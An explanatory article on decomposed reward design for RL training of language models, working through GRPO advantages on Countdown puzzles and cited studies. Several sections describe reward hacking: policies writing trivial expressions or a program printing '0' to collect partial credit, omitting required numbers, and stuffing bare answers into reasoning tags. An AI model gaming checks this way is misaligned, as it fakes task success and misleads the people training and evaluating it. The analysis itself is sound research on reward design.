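# Decomposed rewards in reinforcement learning: how separate checks on format, execution, use of inputs and final answer change what a policy learns

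## What is a decomposed reward, and how does a policy learn from it?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A decomposed reward is one that a program computes from several separate checks on the same output. These might test whether the output has the right structure, runs without crashing, avoids forbidden inputs, and gives the correct final answer. The alternative is a pass-or-fail reward, which is 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for everything else.

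Most current work on decomposed rewards trains language models. The *policy* is then the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given a prompt and the text so far. Sampling tokens one at a time until the model stops produces one complete output, called a *rollout*. Training changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, and so changes which rollouts it tends to produce.

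A program can score an answer when its correctness is a matter of fact. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs of this kind, defines a verifiable reward as one a program can check, as opposed to one from a second neural network that approximates somebody's judgment. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods that train on such rewards. In the best-known case, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a decomposed reward that had one rule for accuracy and another for format, which required the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models in this training because a policy heavily optimised against such a model tends to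 find outputs that score well without doing the task.

A reward can have parts without being verifiable. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist of small requirements and has a language model judge the response on each one. When the policy judged its own responses, it became too lenient and the reward inflated until the team added explicit safeguards. Code that evaluates an arithmetic expression does not become more lenient during training, although it can still contain a badly chosen rule.

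### Four kinds of component

Each separately checked part of a reward is a *component*, or term. Four kinds cover nearly all of the checks in use:

- A *format term* checks whether the output has the required structure, such as tags or parsable syntax. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), a project on mathematical reasoning, pays 0.1 for an answer inside the proper delimiters and adds that to the score for accuracy.
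- An *execution term* checks whether the output runs without error, whatever result it gives. A program that finishes and prints the wrong number passes.
- A *resource-use term* checks whether the output uses only permitted inputs, or stays within a budget of tokens or tool calls.
- An *outcome term* checks whether the final result is correct.

*Partial credit* is reward given to an output that passes some checks but is not fully correct, and it can be large. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the reward they used for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which they took from an earlier project. It gives 0.125 for each of four tags in its proper place, minus 0.001 for every token after the last tag. It adds 0.5 for roughly the right layout, another 0.5 for exactly the right layout including line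 breaks, 0.5 if the answer is an integer, and 2 if the answer is correct. A wrong integer in a perfect layout therefore earns 2 out of a maximum of 4.

A single outcome term can also give partial credit, without separate checks. For small Sudoku puzzles, the same team gives the model a reward equal to the fraction of blank cells it fills correctly.

### One puzzle, scored three ways

Researchers in this area often use Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that equals the target by combining the numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) trains on a public collection of 450,000 such puzzles. Training needs no answer key, because the target is in the prompt and a program can evaluate the model's expression.

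Take the numbers 25, 4, 6 and 3 and the target 97. The rule is that the expression must use each number exactly once, as in the definition that Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, give. Suppose the policy produces five responses:

| Response | Answer tags | Evaluates | Each number once | Equals 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | no | no | no | no |
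| (b) "25*4-" | yes | no | no | no |
| (c) "25*4-3" | yes | yes | no, omits the 6 | yes |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | yes | yes | yes | no, gives 103 |
| (e) "25*4-(6-3)" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The four columns of checks are, in order, the format, execution, resource-use and outcome terms. Response (a) fails all four because the program finds no tags and so has no expression to examine.

A pass-or-fail reward gives 1 to response (e) and 0 to the rest. For a *nested score*, the program runs the checks in order and stops at the first failure, so a later check counts only if all earlier ones pass. For example, passing the check on tags could bring the score to 0.1, evaluation to 0.2, legal use of the numbers to 0.3, and hitting the target to 1. *Independent checks* each add their own weight when passed, regardless of the others, for example 0.1 for tags, 0.1 for evaluation, 0.1 for legal use and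 0.7 for hitting the target.

| Response | Pass-or-fail | Nested | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) "25*4-" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (c) "25*4-3" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (e) "25*4-(6-3)" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two decomposed rewards give the same scores to four responses but very different scores to "25*4-3". That expression breaks the rules by leaving out the 6, which makes the puzzle easy. Under independent checks it earns 0.9, three times as much as the legal attempt that came to 103 and only 0.1 less than a valid solution.

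Making format worth less than accuracy is a common precaution, but it does not help here. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives at most 0.75 for format and 1.0 for accuracy, so a well-formatted wrong answer can never beat a correct one. The independent weights above meet the same condition (0.3 against 0.7). But the condition only guarantees that expressions equal to 97 outscore those that aren't, and the illegal expression in response (c) does equal 97. A stricter outcome term would help, one that gives 0.7 only if the expression equals 97 *and* uses each number once. Response (c) would then drop to 0.2, and for these five responses the independent scores would match the nested ones exactly, so the whole gap comes from the outcome check ignoring whether each number is used once.

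Published Countdown rewards give partial credit for different things. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives 1 for a correct response, 0.1 for a wrong one in the proper format, and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues get the same values by giving 0.1 for formatting the final expression and adding 0.9 if it is correct. Zhu and colleagues give 0.1 for using the right numbers but missing the target, so "25*4+6-3" earns 0.1 and "25*4-3", which omits the 6, earns nothing. The scoring rules in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) give 0.4 to any readable but incorrect equation, whether the fault is in the numbers, the result or the evaluation.

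PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown* lets an expression use each number *at most* once, so "25*4-3" is correct and earns the full 1.0. Two papers that report accuracy on Countdown may therefore refer to different tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by recording separately whether the expression evaluates, whether it equals the target, and whether it uses exactly the given numbers. However, it uses these checks to monitor a model's reasoning, not to compute a reward.

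### From a score to an update

A score by itself changes nothing. The step from scores to new parameters goes through the *policy gradient*. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces that rollout. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns, the direction in which to move the parameters is

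$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts and over rollouts sampled from the policy. In words: sample a rollout, find the change in the parameters that would make that rollout more probable, and multiply the change by a number $A$. A positive $A$ makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative $A$ makes it less likely, and the size of $A$ sets how hard the push is.

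The reward enters this formula only as part of the multiplier, so the scoring program doesn't have to be differentiable. It can search for tags, call a Python interpreter and query a database.

In REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, $A$ is just the reward. This works on average but is noisy. Under the nested score, which gives partial credit, REINFORCE would push up every response from (b) to (e), including the failures, and only the size of the push would differ. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the policy's average score on that prompt. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts always sum to 1, so pushing all of them up by the same amount has no net effect. The result of the subtraction is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the policy's average.

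Estimating that average used to require a second large network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without one. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

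that is, its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The full GRPO objective also clips the incentive for large changes in a token's probability, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Neither addition affects the ranking of the rollouts.

Now treat the five Countdown responses as one group. Under the nested score the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation about 0.354. Under pass-or-fail they are 0.2 and 0.4, and under independent checks 0.46 and about 0.413. The advantages come out as follows:

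| Response | Pass-or-fail | Nested | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | -0.50 | -0.90 | -1.11 |
| (b) "25*4-" | -0.50 | -0.62 | -0.87 |
| (c) "25*4-3" | -0.50 | -0.34 | +1.07 |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | -0.50 | -0.06 | -0.39 |
| (e) "25*4-(6-3)" | +2.00 | +1.92 | +1.31 |

(These use the standard deviation that divides by $G$, as Wang and colleagues write it. Code that divides by $G-1$ would shrink every number here by about a tenth.)

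Pass-or-fail scoring gives all four failures the same negative advantage. The nested score gives the correct response almost the same advantage as before but separates the failures. The response without tags gets a negative advantage sixteen times as large as that of the legal expression that came to 103, whose advantage is close to zero. Except under independent checks, partial credit does not make any failure more likely in this group, because the one success raises the mean above all of them. Under independent checks, the illegal expression gets a clearly positive advantage, so the update trains the policy to drop inconvenient numbers.

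Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive factor, doesn't change the formula's result, so only the ratios between differences in score matter when reading the weights in a published reward. For a set of competition maths problems, Zhu and colleagues list a format reward that gives 0.25 even to an answer with none of the required markup. Under GRPO, that minimum has no effect on learning because subtracting the mean cancels it.

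Park and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the nested advantages above become plain differences from the mean, running from -0.32 to +0.68. The argument for skipping the division, as Wang and colleagues report in their account of the open model OLMo 3, is that it inflates the advantages on prompts where the scores hardly vary, which tend to be far too easy or far too hard. This matters with partial credit because the scores also hardly vary in a group of near-identical failures.

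### Credit between rollouts, and credit between tokens

*Credit assignment* means deciding what to make more or less likely because of a reward, and the phrase covers two problems.

GRPO's advantage assigns credit between rollouts, determining which of the five responses should gain probability and which should lose it. Standard GRPO doesn't assign credit between the tokens of a single rollout. Every token in a completion gets the same value, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Under the nested score, each token of response (c) receives -0.34, including its correctly placed tags and its sensible opening, "25*4". Each token of response (e) receives +1.92, including any muddled reasoning before the model happened on the answer.

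Splitting the reward into components does not fix this by itself. The program may score the tags as correct and the numbers as wrong, but once it adds these scores together, the update applies the total to the whole text.

Some of the lost detail does come back through comparison across the group. A rough way to see it is to add up the advantages of all the responses that share a property:

| Property | Responses | Pass-or-fail | Nested | Independent |
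|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | b, c, d, e | +0.50 | +0.90 | +1.11 |
| Evaluates | c, d, e | +1.00 | +1.52 | +1.99 |
| Each number once | d, e | +1.50 | +1.86 | +0.92 |
| Equals 97 | c, e | +1.50 | +1.58 | +2.37 |

These sums are only a rough guide to the direction of learning, because the same token appears in different contexts in different responses and GRPO also averages over the length of each response. Even the pass-or-fail reward teaches the tags a little, because the one success had them and one of the failures did not. The nested score strengthens the push towards all four properties, most of all towards writing an answer that evaluates. Independent checks weaken the push towards legal use of the numbers, even though that reward includes a term for it, because the outcome term has seven times the weight and, in this group, rewards an illegal response.

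Giving different parts of a rollout different credit requires an additional mechanism. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a learned model scores every reasoning step. The method normalises these scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. An early mistake therefore counts against the tokens in and before that step, but not against later ones. On two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this beat scoring the final output alone. However, it relies on a learned scorer, which brings back the weakness that verifiable rewards avoid. *VICT* (2026), a method for agents that act over many steps, tries to avoid this weakness by using the program that checks the outcome to redistribute the advantage within a rollout.

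### Why split a reward at all

Pass-or-fail has an obvious virtue, which is that it pays for nothing except the thing the designer wants. Its trouble starts when every rollout in a group fails. All the scores are then 0, every score equals the mean, and all the advantages are zero. GRPO has nothing to compare and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. (The same happens when every rollout succeeds, but there the policy has less to learn.)

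This is normal on hard tasks. If a policy solves a puzzle once in a hundred independent tries on average, a group of four rollouts, the size Park and colleagues use for most of their training, contains no success 96% of the time. The figure is 85% with the 16 rollouts Zhu and colleagues use, and still 53% with the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Some training recipes discard such groups and sample other prompts, a technique Wang and colleagues list as dynamic sampling. This saves computation, but the policy doesn't learn to solve the hardest problems.

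The other option is to give partial credit. Five failed responses can still differ in how far they got, and a decomposed reward ranks them by those differences. The ranking might lead the policy towards the solution or only towards a failure that scores higher. Dash and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their checklists, which give a denser signal than pass-or-fail but can also reward incomplete responses.

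The extra signal helps more when the policy would otherwise often fail outright. *VERIFY-RL* found that elaborate reward shaping added only 1.0 points over its simple sum of accuracy and a 0.1 format term. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model in that project could already solve 32% of the hardest problems before training, so groups with no successes must have been fairly rare. A small gain is expected in that case, and it doesn't show how much partial credit would help a policy that almost never succeeds.

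## What do rewards for format and for legal use of inputs teach?

The easiest partial credit to earn is for an answer that a program can read. A format reward gives this credit for structure alone, such as putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags, putting the final answer in a box, or making a tool call that fits its schema. A check on legal use of inputs is slightly harder to pass because the policy has to take the right material from the prompt. A rollout can pass both checks without solving the problem.

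### Why a policy learns the format first

Many later projects adopted the two rules that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one for accuracy and one for format. The format rule is useful partly because a program has to find the final answer before it can compare it with the right one. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used a typical version to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open models, on questions about what the characters in a story believe. A response earns 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. The program checks the answer only if the format is right, and a correct answer adds 1. TinyZero, a public reproduction of DeepSeek's approach on Countdown, gives 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

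Policies tend to learn the tags quickly, and the reason is mostly statistical. Under GRPO, a check can influence the update only if some rollouts in the group pass it and others fail. If each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both passes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Rollouts that pass the check | Groups with both passes and failures |
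|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

If a model writes the tags half the time and solves 1% of the puzzles, nearly every group contains responses both with and without the tags, but only about one in thirteen contains both correct and incorrect answers. The early updates therefore mostly teach the model the format.

Giving format a small weight doesn't slow the learning of format much under GRPO. If a group contains no correct answer, its scores differ only by the format reward, say 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that reward. With four tagged and four untagged failures, the advantages are +1 and -1 whether the reward for tags is 0.1 or 10. In an algorithm that skips the division, a reward of 0.1 would produce advantages a tenth as large as a reward of 1 would.

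The bottom rows of the table show why the signal then disappears. Once nearly every rollout has its tags, the format term adds the same 0.1 to every score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The term still penalises an occasional missing tag. In a group of seven tagged failures and one untagged failure, the untagged one gets an advantage of -2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. This keeps the policy using the tags, but it doesn't favour a nearly correct answer over nonsense.

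### Training on format alone

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the outcome term and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model specialised for mathematics. Any response with at least one non-empty LaTeX box earned a reward of 1, even if the answer in the box was wrong. The model's standard system prompt already includes an instruction to box the answer, so the reward mostly encouraged the model to follow it.

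With the format reward, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose 13.8 points from 49.4% after 300 training steps. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Even rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1. The format reward produced the smallest gain in this comparison.

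Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on how often the model writes code, with little role for boxes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Under the format reward, the share with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps.

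In their breakdown at step 150, the model solved 110 more of the 500 problems than at the start, and this switch accounts for 83 of them. The model used code on 466 problems, up from 325. On the 152 problems where it had moved from prose to code, its accuracy rose from 24% to 78%.

They also tested the explanation by rewarding a boxed answer only if the response did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving the model, but rewarding correct answers under the same ban still worked. So for this model, nearly all the benefit of the format reward came from a habit that the original reward did not check for, while the reward for correct answers taught something further.

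Bringing out a habit that the model already has doesn't require 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" gained 15.0 points with no training. In a critique of similar results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a reasoning gain from reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. The format reward met that standard at step 150, with a gain of 22.0 points, but fell just short of it at step 300, which suggests that longer training lost part of the improvement.

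The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, reports a gain of 19.8 points from rewarding format, while Chandak and colleagues quote a version of the abstract that gives 16.4 points.

#### Other model families

The result did not carry over to most other families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly with the format reward. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performed roughly the same as before, and its fine-tuned version, OLMo2-7B-SFT, got worse. Meta's Llama models gained little or declined under the rewards that ignored correctness.

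The fine-tuned OLMo model also writes code, in 98% of its responses, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a box only in responses without Python, the model gained 8.9 points. The box requirement was unchanged, but the added condition moved the model away from its less accurate method, much as the plain format reward had moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B toward its more accurate one.

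Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this account. It too was less accurate with code than without it (39.9% against 61.5%), but the format reward did not reduce its use of code, so its improvement must have another source, possibly the grading. The team told Qwen2.5-Math in a system prompt to box its answer and gave the other models no system prompt. If answers are extracted from boxes, a model that learns to write boxes will score higher without getting better at mathematics.

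*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) discusses this confound for tests outside the training domain. It also describes a safeguard in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code for multiple-choice questions. If the extraction function doesn't return a letter from A to E, another step reads a letter from the text. Without such a fallback, the effect of a format reward can look like a gain in ability.

#### Why would such a weak reward work?

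Researchers disagree about the mechanism. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, GRPO's limit on large changes in a token's probability. The limit is a ratio, for instance 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, while a rare token soon does. Likely tokens, and the habits they belong to, can therefore become more common even if the rewards are noise.

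The clipping explanation fits random rewards better than format rewards. Random scores keep differing within a group throughout training, but format scores become identical once every rollout has a boxed answer. All advantages are then zero, so there is nothing to clip. When the team tested a constant reward, the model did not change.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, gives two explanations for the gains besides clipping. One is that the gains depend on how strong the model is, since they also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. The other is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructs the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so its training data probably included many of them. *Spurious Rewards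 Paradox* (2026) builds on the contamination explanation, hypothesizing that rewards unrelated to reasoning, including format-only rewards, make the model retrieve stored answers.

The results on newer problems favour contamination. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for strong school students, rewarding format raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate the training data of every model in the study, the alternative rewards changed scores by between -0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. The effect of the Python ban is harder to explain by recall alone, unless writing code is what triggers recall of the stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

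### Correct tags with no reasoning inside

The usual format reward requires reasoning tags because its designers want the model to reason, but the program can only check that the tags are there. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to address this problem for models that answer multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. In an earlier project, Med-RLVR, models had broken the intended structure in two ways.

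In one case, the model gives its answer where the reasoning should be. When asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, it writes a single sentence inside the reasoning tags, stating that ketotifen eye drops are the best treatment, and then picks option B. The response passes an ordinary format check because all the tags are in place. In the other case, the model reasons step by step but puts the text outside the tags.

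Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each:

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and -1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the opening reasoning tag. For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a small language model turns the reasoning into a vector and compares it with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty.

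With these weights, the penalty for a bare answer can't exceed 0.5. A correct letter after an empty announcement with a similarity of 0.8 still earns 0.6, while careful reasoning that ends in the wrong letter earns 0. The penalty encourages the policy to add reasoning to answers it would get right anyway, but guessing the letter remains worthwhile.

They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam set and 200 from a different health benchmark. The table compares the original models, versions fine-tuned without the penalties, and versions fine-tuned with them.

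| Model and test | Violations: original / without / with penalties | Accuracy: original / without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 60% / 23% / 5% | 10% / 34% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other benchmark | 57% / 45% / 20% | 12% / 19% / 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam | 3% / 11% / 6% | 41% / 41% / 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other benchmark | 30% / 32% / 36% | 18% / 20% / 15% |

The penalties helped Qwen, which often broke the structure before fine-tuning. Llama rarely broke it on the exam questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased Llama's violations there, and the penalties reversed part of that increase. On the other benchmark, the Llama version trained with penalties had the most violations and the lowest accuracy. The accuracy differences on the exam are too small to interpret, given the reported spread of 9 points for Llama and 30 for Qwen.

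The violation rates may also be too low because Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detectors that set the penalties. A policy that learned to announce its answer in unusual words, or to pad the announcement with filler, would escape the penalty and also go uncounted in the evaluation. Fifteen human raters preferred the penalised Llama's responses, but they compared them with the original model's, so their preference could reflect the fine-tuning rather than the penalties.

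### Two ways to reward a wrong Countdown answer

Legal use of inputs is easier to check than reasoning. In Countdown, a program only has to list the numbers in the expression and compare them with the numbers in the prompt. (Limits on tokens or tool calls are also resource-use terms, but they concern how much a policy spends, not what it uses.)

Countdown rewards that give 0.1 to some wrong answers differ in which answers qualify. TinyZero follows what one could call the tag rule, which gives 0.1 to any wrong answer in the proper format. Zhu and colleagues follow the number rule, which gives 0.1 to a wrong answer only if it uses the right numbers.

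The running example, with the numbers 25, 4, 6 and 3 and the target 97, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a group contains only the four failures, and the format check examines only the tags. The scores and GRPO advantages are then:

| Response | Tag rule: score | Tag rule: advantage | Number rule: score | Number rule: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) no answer tags | 0 | -1.73 | 0 | -0.58 |
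| (b) "25*4-" | 0.1 | +0.58 | 0 | -0.58 |
| (c) "25*4-3" | 0.1 | +0.58 | 0 | -0.58 |
| (d) "25*4+6-3" | 0.1 | +0.58 | 0.1 | +1.73 |

The tag rule pushes the policy to include the tags, but it gives the same reward whatever is inside them, so a broken expression gets as much as a legal attempt that came to 103. Of these two, the number rule rewards only the legal attempt.

The easiest way to earn the 0.1 also depends on the rule. Under the tag rule, the policy can write "1+1" for every puzzle without reading it. Under the number rule, it has to copy the numbers from the prompt, but it can just add them. For example, "25+4+6+3" comes to 38 and earns 0.1.

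Both are shortcuts, but adding up the numbers is closer to the task because every solution must use each number exactly once. A policy that has learned this rule also has fewer expressions to search. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place brackets, which makes 7,680 legal expressions, many of them equivalent. A policy that guesses among them will sometimes hit the target, and the outcome term can reinforce those hits, whereas a policy that always writes "1+1" will almost never hit it.

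Early in training, if only 1% of rollouts use the right numbers, the number rule gives no signal in about 92% of groups of eight, while the tag rule may be teaching the format in nearly every group. This disadvantage matters less for a model that already writes the tags reliably. A nested score removes the need to choose between the two rules by giving a small reward for the tags and a little more for legal numbers.

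Accuracy figures from these projects can't show which rule works better, because the teams also used different models and algorithms. For example, Zhu and colleagues used diffusion models, which produce text by filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right.

### Small models that earned only the format score

Two student projects from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning show the effects of the tag rule in more detail. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on worked examples and then trained it on Countdown puzzles with reinforcement learning. Both gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Because this is coursework and each experiment ran only once, the results are better treated as case reports than as measurements.

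Both projects also used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

In one project, 100 steps of ordinary RLOO training raised accuracy on a single try from 32.8% to 57.8% on puzzles with three or four numbers. On puzzles with five numbers, accuracy fell from 0.41% to 0.16% after training with the same reward and algorithm. The average reward stayed at about 0.1 for the whole run, which is what a policy earns if it always writes a readable answer but almost never a correct one.

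The stall is unsurprising given the calculations above. Five numbers allow 430,080 legal expressions, 56 times as many as four numbers do. At a success rate of 0.41%, about 97% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. If all eight responses in such a group have their tags, each scores 0.1 and gets an advantage of zero. The policy had already learned the format, and it almost never earned the outcome reward.

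The fall in accuracy is less certain. If the student sampled 128 responses for each of 50 test puzzles, as on the easier set, it produced roughly 10 correct responses instead of 26.

The student then added a term for near misses. A program listed every solution to a puzzle and compared the structure of a wrong expression with that of the closest solution. The expression earned up to 0.5 in extra credit, with less credit for more differences. An expression with one wrong operator, for example, scored about 0.4. This raised accuracy on the five-number puzzles to 0.98%, which was still tiny but the only result above the starting point.

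On the easier puzzles, the policy trained with the decomposed reward was less accurate on a single try than the one trained with the simple reward (54.0% against 57.8%). But it was more likely to succeed at least once in 16 tries (77.4% against 72.7%). On a larger set of 400 test puzzles, the single-try deficit shrank to half a percentage point.

An early version of this reward gave the near-miss credit without checking the numbers, and the policy learned to write trivial expressions such as "1+1". The student fixed this by giving that credit only to expressions that used exactly the numbers in the prompt. This is direct evidence for the shortcut that the tag rule allows. But it doesn't cleanly compare the two rules, because the fix changed only the near-miss credit and not the 0.1 for format, and the student reports no scores for the failed version.

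The students in the other project started training on the easiest quarter of the puzzles and added harder ones each time the average reward passed 0.6. With GRPO, this reached 71.6% on a single try after 250 steps, 5.5 points more than GRPO without the ordering. With RLOO, the same ordering left the policy worse than the fine-tuned model it had started from, even though its reward during training was higher than in ordinary RLOO training. The students concluded that the policy had learned to earn the 0.1 reward for format. In the response they print, the policy solves the puzzle correctly, then keeps writing reasoning and tagged answers until it runs out of space.

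That diagnosis is doubtful. Format credit alone can't raise the average reward above 0.1, so the high training reward must have come mostly from solving easy puzzles, and the ordering supplied many of those. The students also write in their technical notes that sampling during training stopped at the first closing answer tag. If so, repeated answers could never have earned any reward, and training didn't teach the policy to stop after its first answer.

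They credit GRPO's clipping and normalisation with preventing the failure. Clipping may have helped keep the updates small, but normalisation is unlikely to protect against format credit. In a group without a correct answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes a 0.1 reward for tags count as much as a full point would.

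## Does rewarding code that runs lead to code that works?

A wrong program might fail to compile, crash partway through, or finish and print the wrong answer. These failures are easy to detect automatically, and researchers scored them differently before GRPO existed.

According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), CompCoder (2022) rewarded code that compiled and penalised code that didn't. *CodeRL* (2022) used unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the expected one. It graded programs by four outcomes: compile error, runtime error, failed test and passed test. A second network, the critic, learned to predict each program's outcome, and CodeRL used it to score individual tokens. RLTF (2023) added feedback based on the compiler's error messages and the location of the error. *Process-Supervised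 Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) still lists sparse rewards and unstable training among the problems of these methods.

CodeRL's four outcomes seem to be ordered by progress, with a program that runs but gives a wrong answer ranked above one that crashes. This order makes sense for a programmer fixing one bug after another, but a policy can also move from crashing to giving a wrong answer by leaving out whatever might crash, including the attempt to solve the problem.

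### Credit for finishing without an error

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of this kind of credit. It uses GRPO to train models in programming languages with little training data, such as Lua, OCaml and Fortran. Every problem asks for a program that reads some input and prints a single correct answer, so one checker works for all the languages. The normal reward is pass-or-fail.

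They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twice on 5,369 competition problems in Lua. A program that passed every test still earned 1, but one that ran without an error and gave a wrong answer now earned 0.2. The table shows how often the models' programs passed all tests on a Lua version of LiveCodeBench (a benchmark of competition problems) and on 105 held-out problems from the same source as the training problems.

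| Reward | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.00% | not reported |
| Pass-or-fail | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 for finishing, run 1 | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 for finishing, run 2 | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The LiveCodeBench scores are weak evidence on their own. Two more pass-or-fail runs scored 19.87% and 21.58%, and the lower score is slightly below that of the better run with partial credit. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, equivalent to about 26 solved problems for the pass-or-fail run and 14 and 16 for the runs with partial credit, but only one pass-or-fail run has a score on those problems. Both runs with partial credit still finished well above the original model's 11%, so the extra 0.2 did not stop the policy from learning.

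The training rewards and the generated programs both support the held-out result. During training, the average reward from the 0.2 component rose faster than that from full solutions. In the outputs the team inspected, the models often labeled their answer a "draft" and then produced a program unrelated to the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the partial component rose faster. Suppose that in a group of 32 programs, the size this team normally uses, one is correct, 15 finish with a wrong answer, and 16 crash. The advantages are:

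| Program | Number in group | Pass-or-fail | With 0.2 for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +5.57 | +4.72 |
| Finishes, wrong answer | 15 | -0.18 | +0.40 |
| Crashes | 16 | -0.18 | -0.67 |

With partial credit, the 15 wrong programs have a combined advantage of about +6.1, more than the correct program's. The update treats a serious attempt with a small bug the same as a program that prints "0", and printing "0" is the safer way to earn the 0.2 because a serious attempt might crash.

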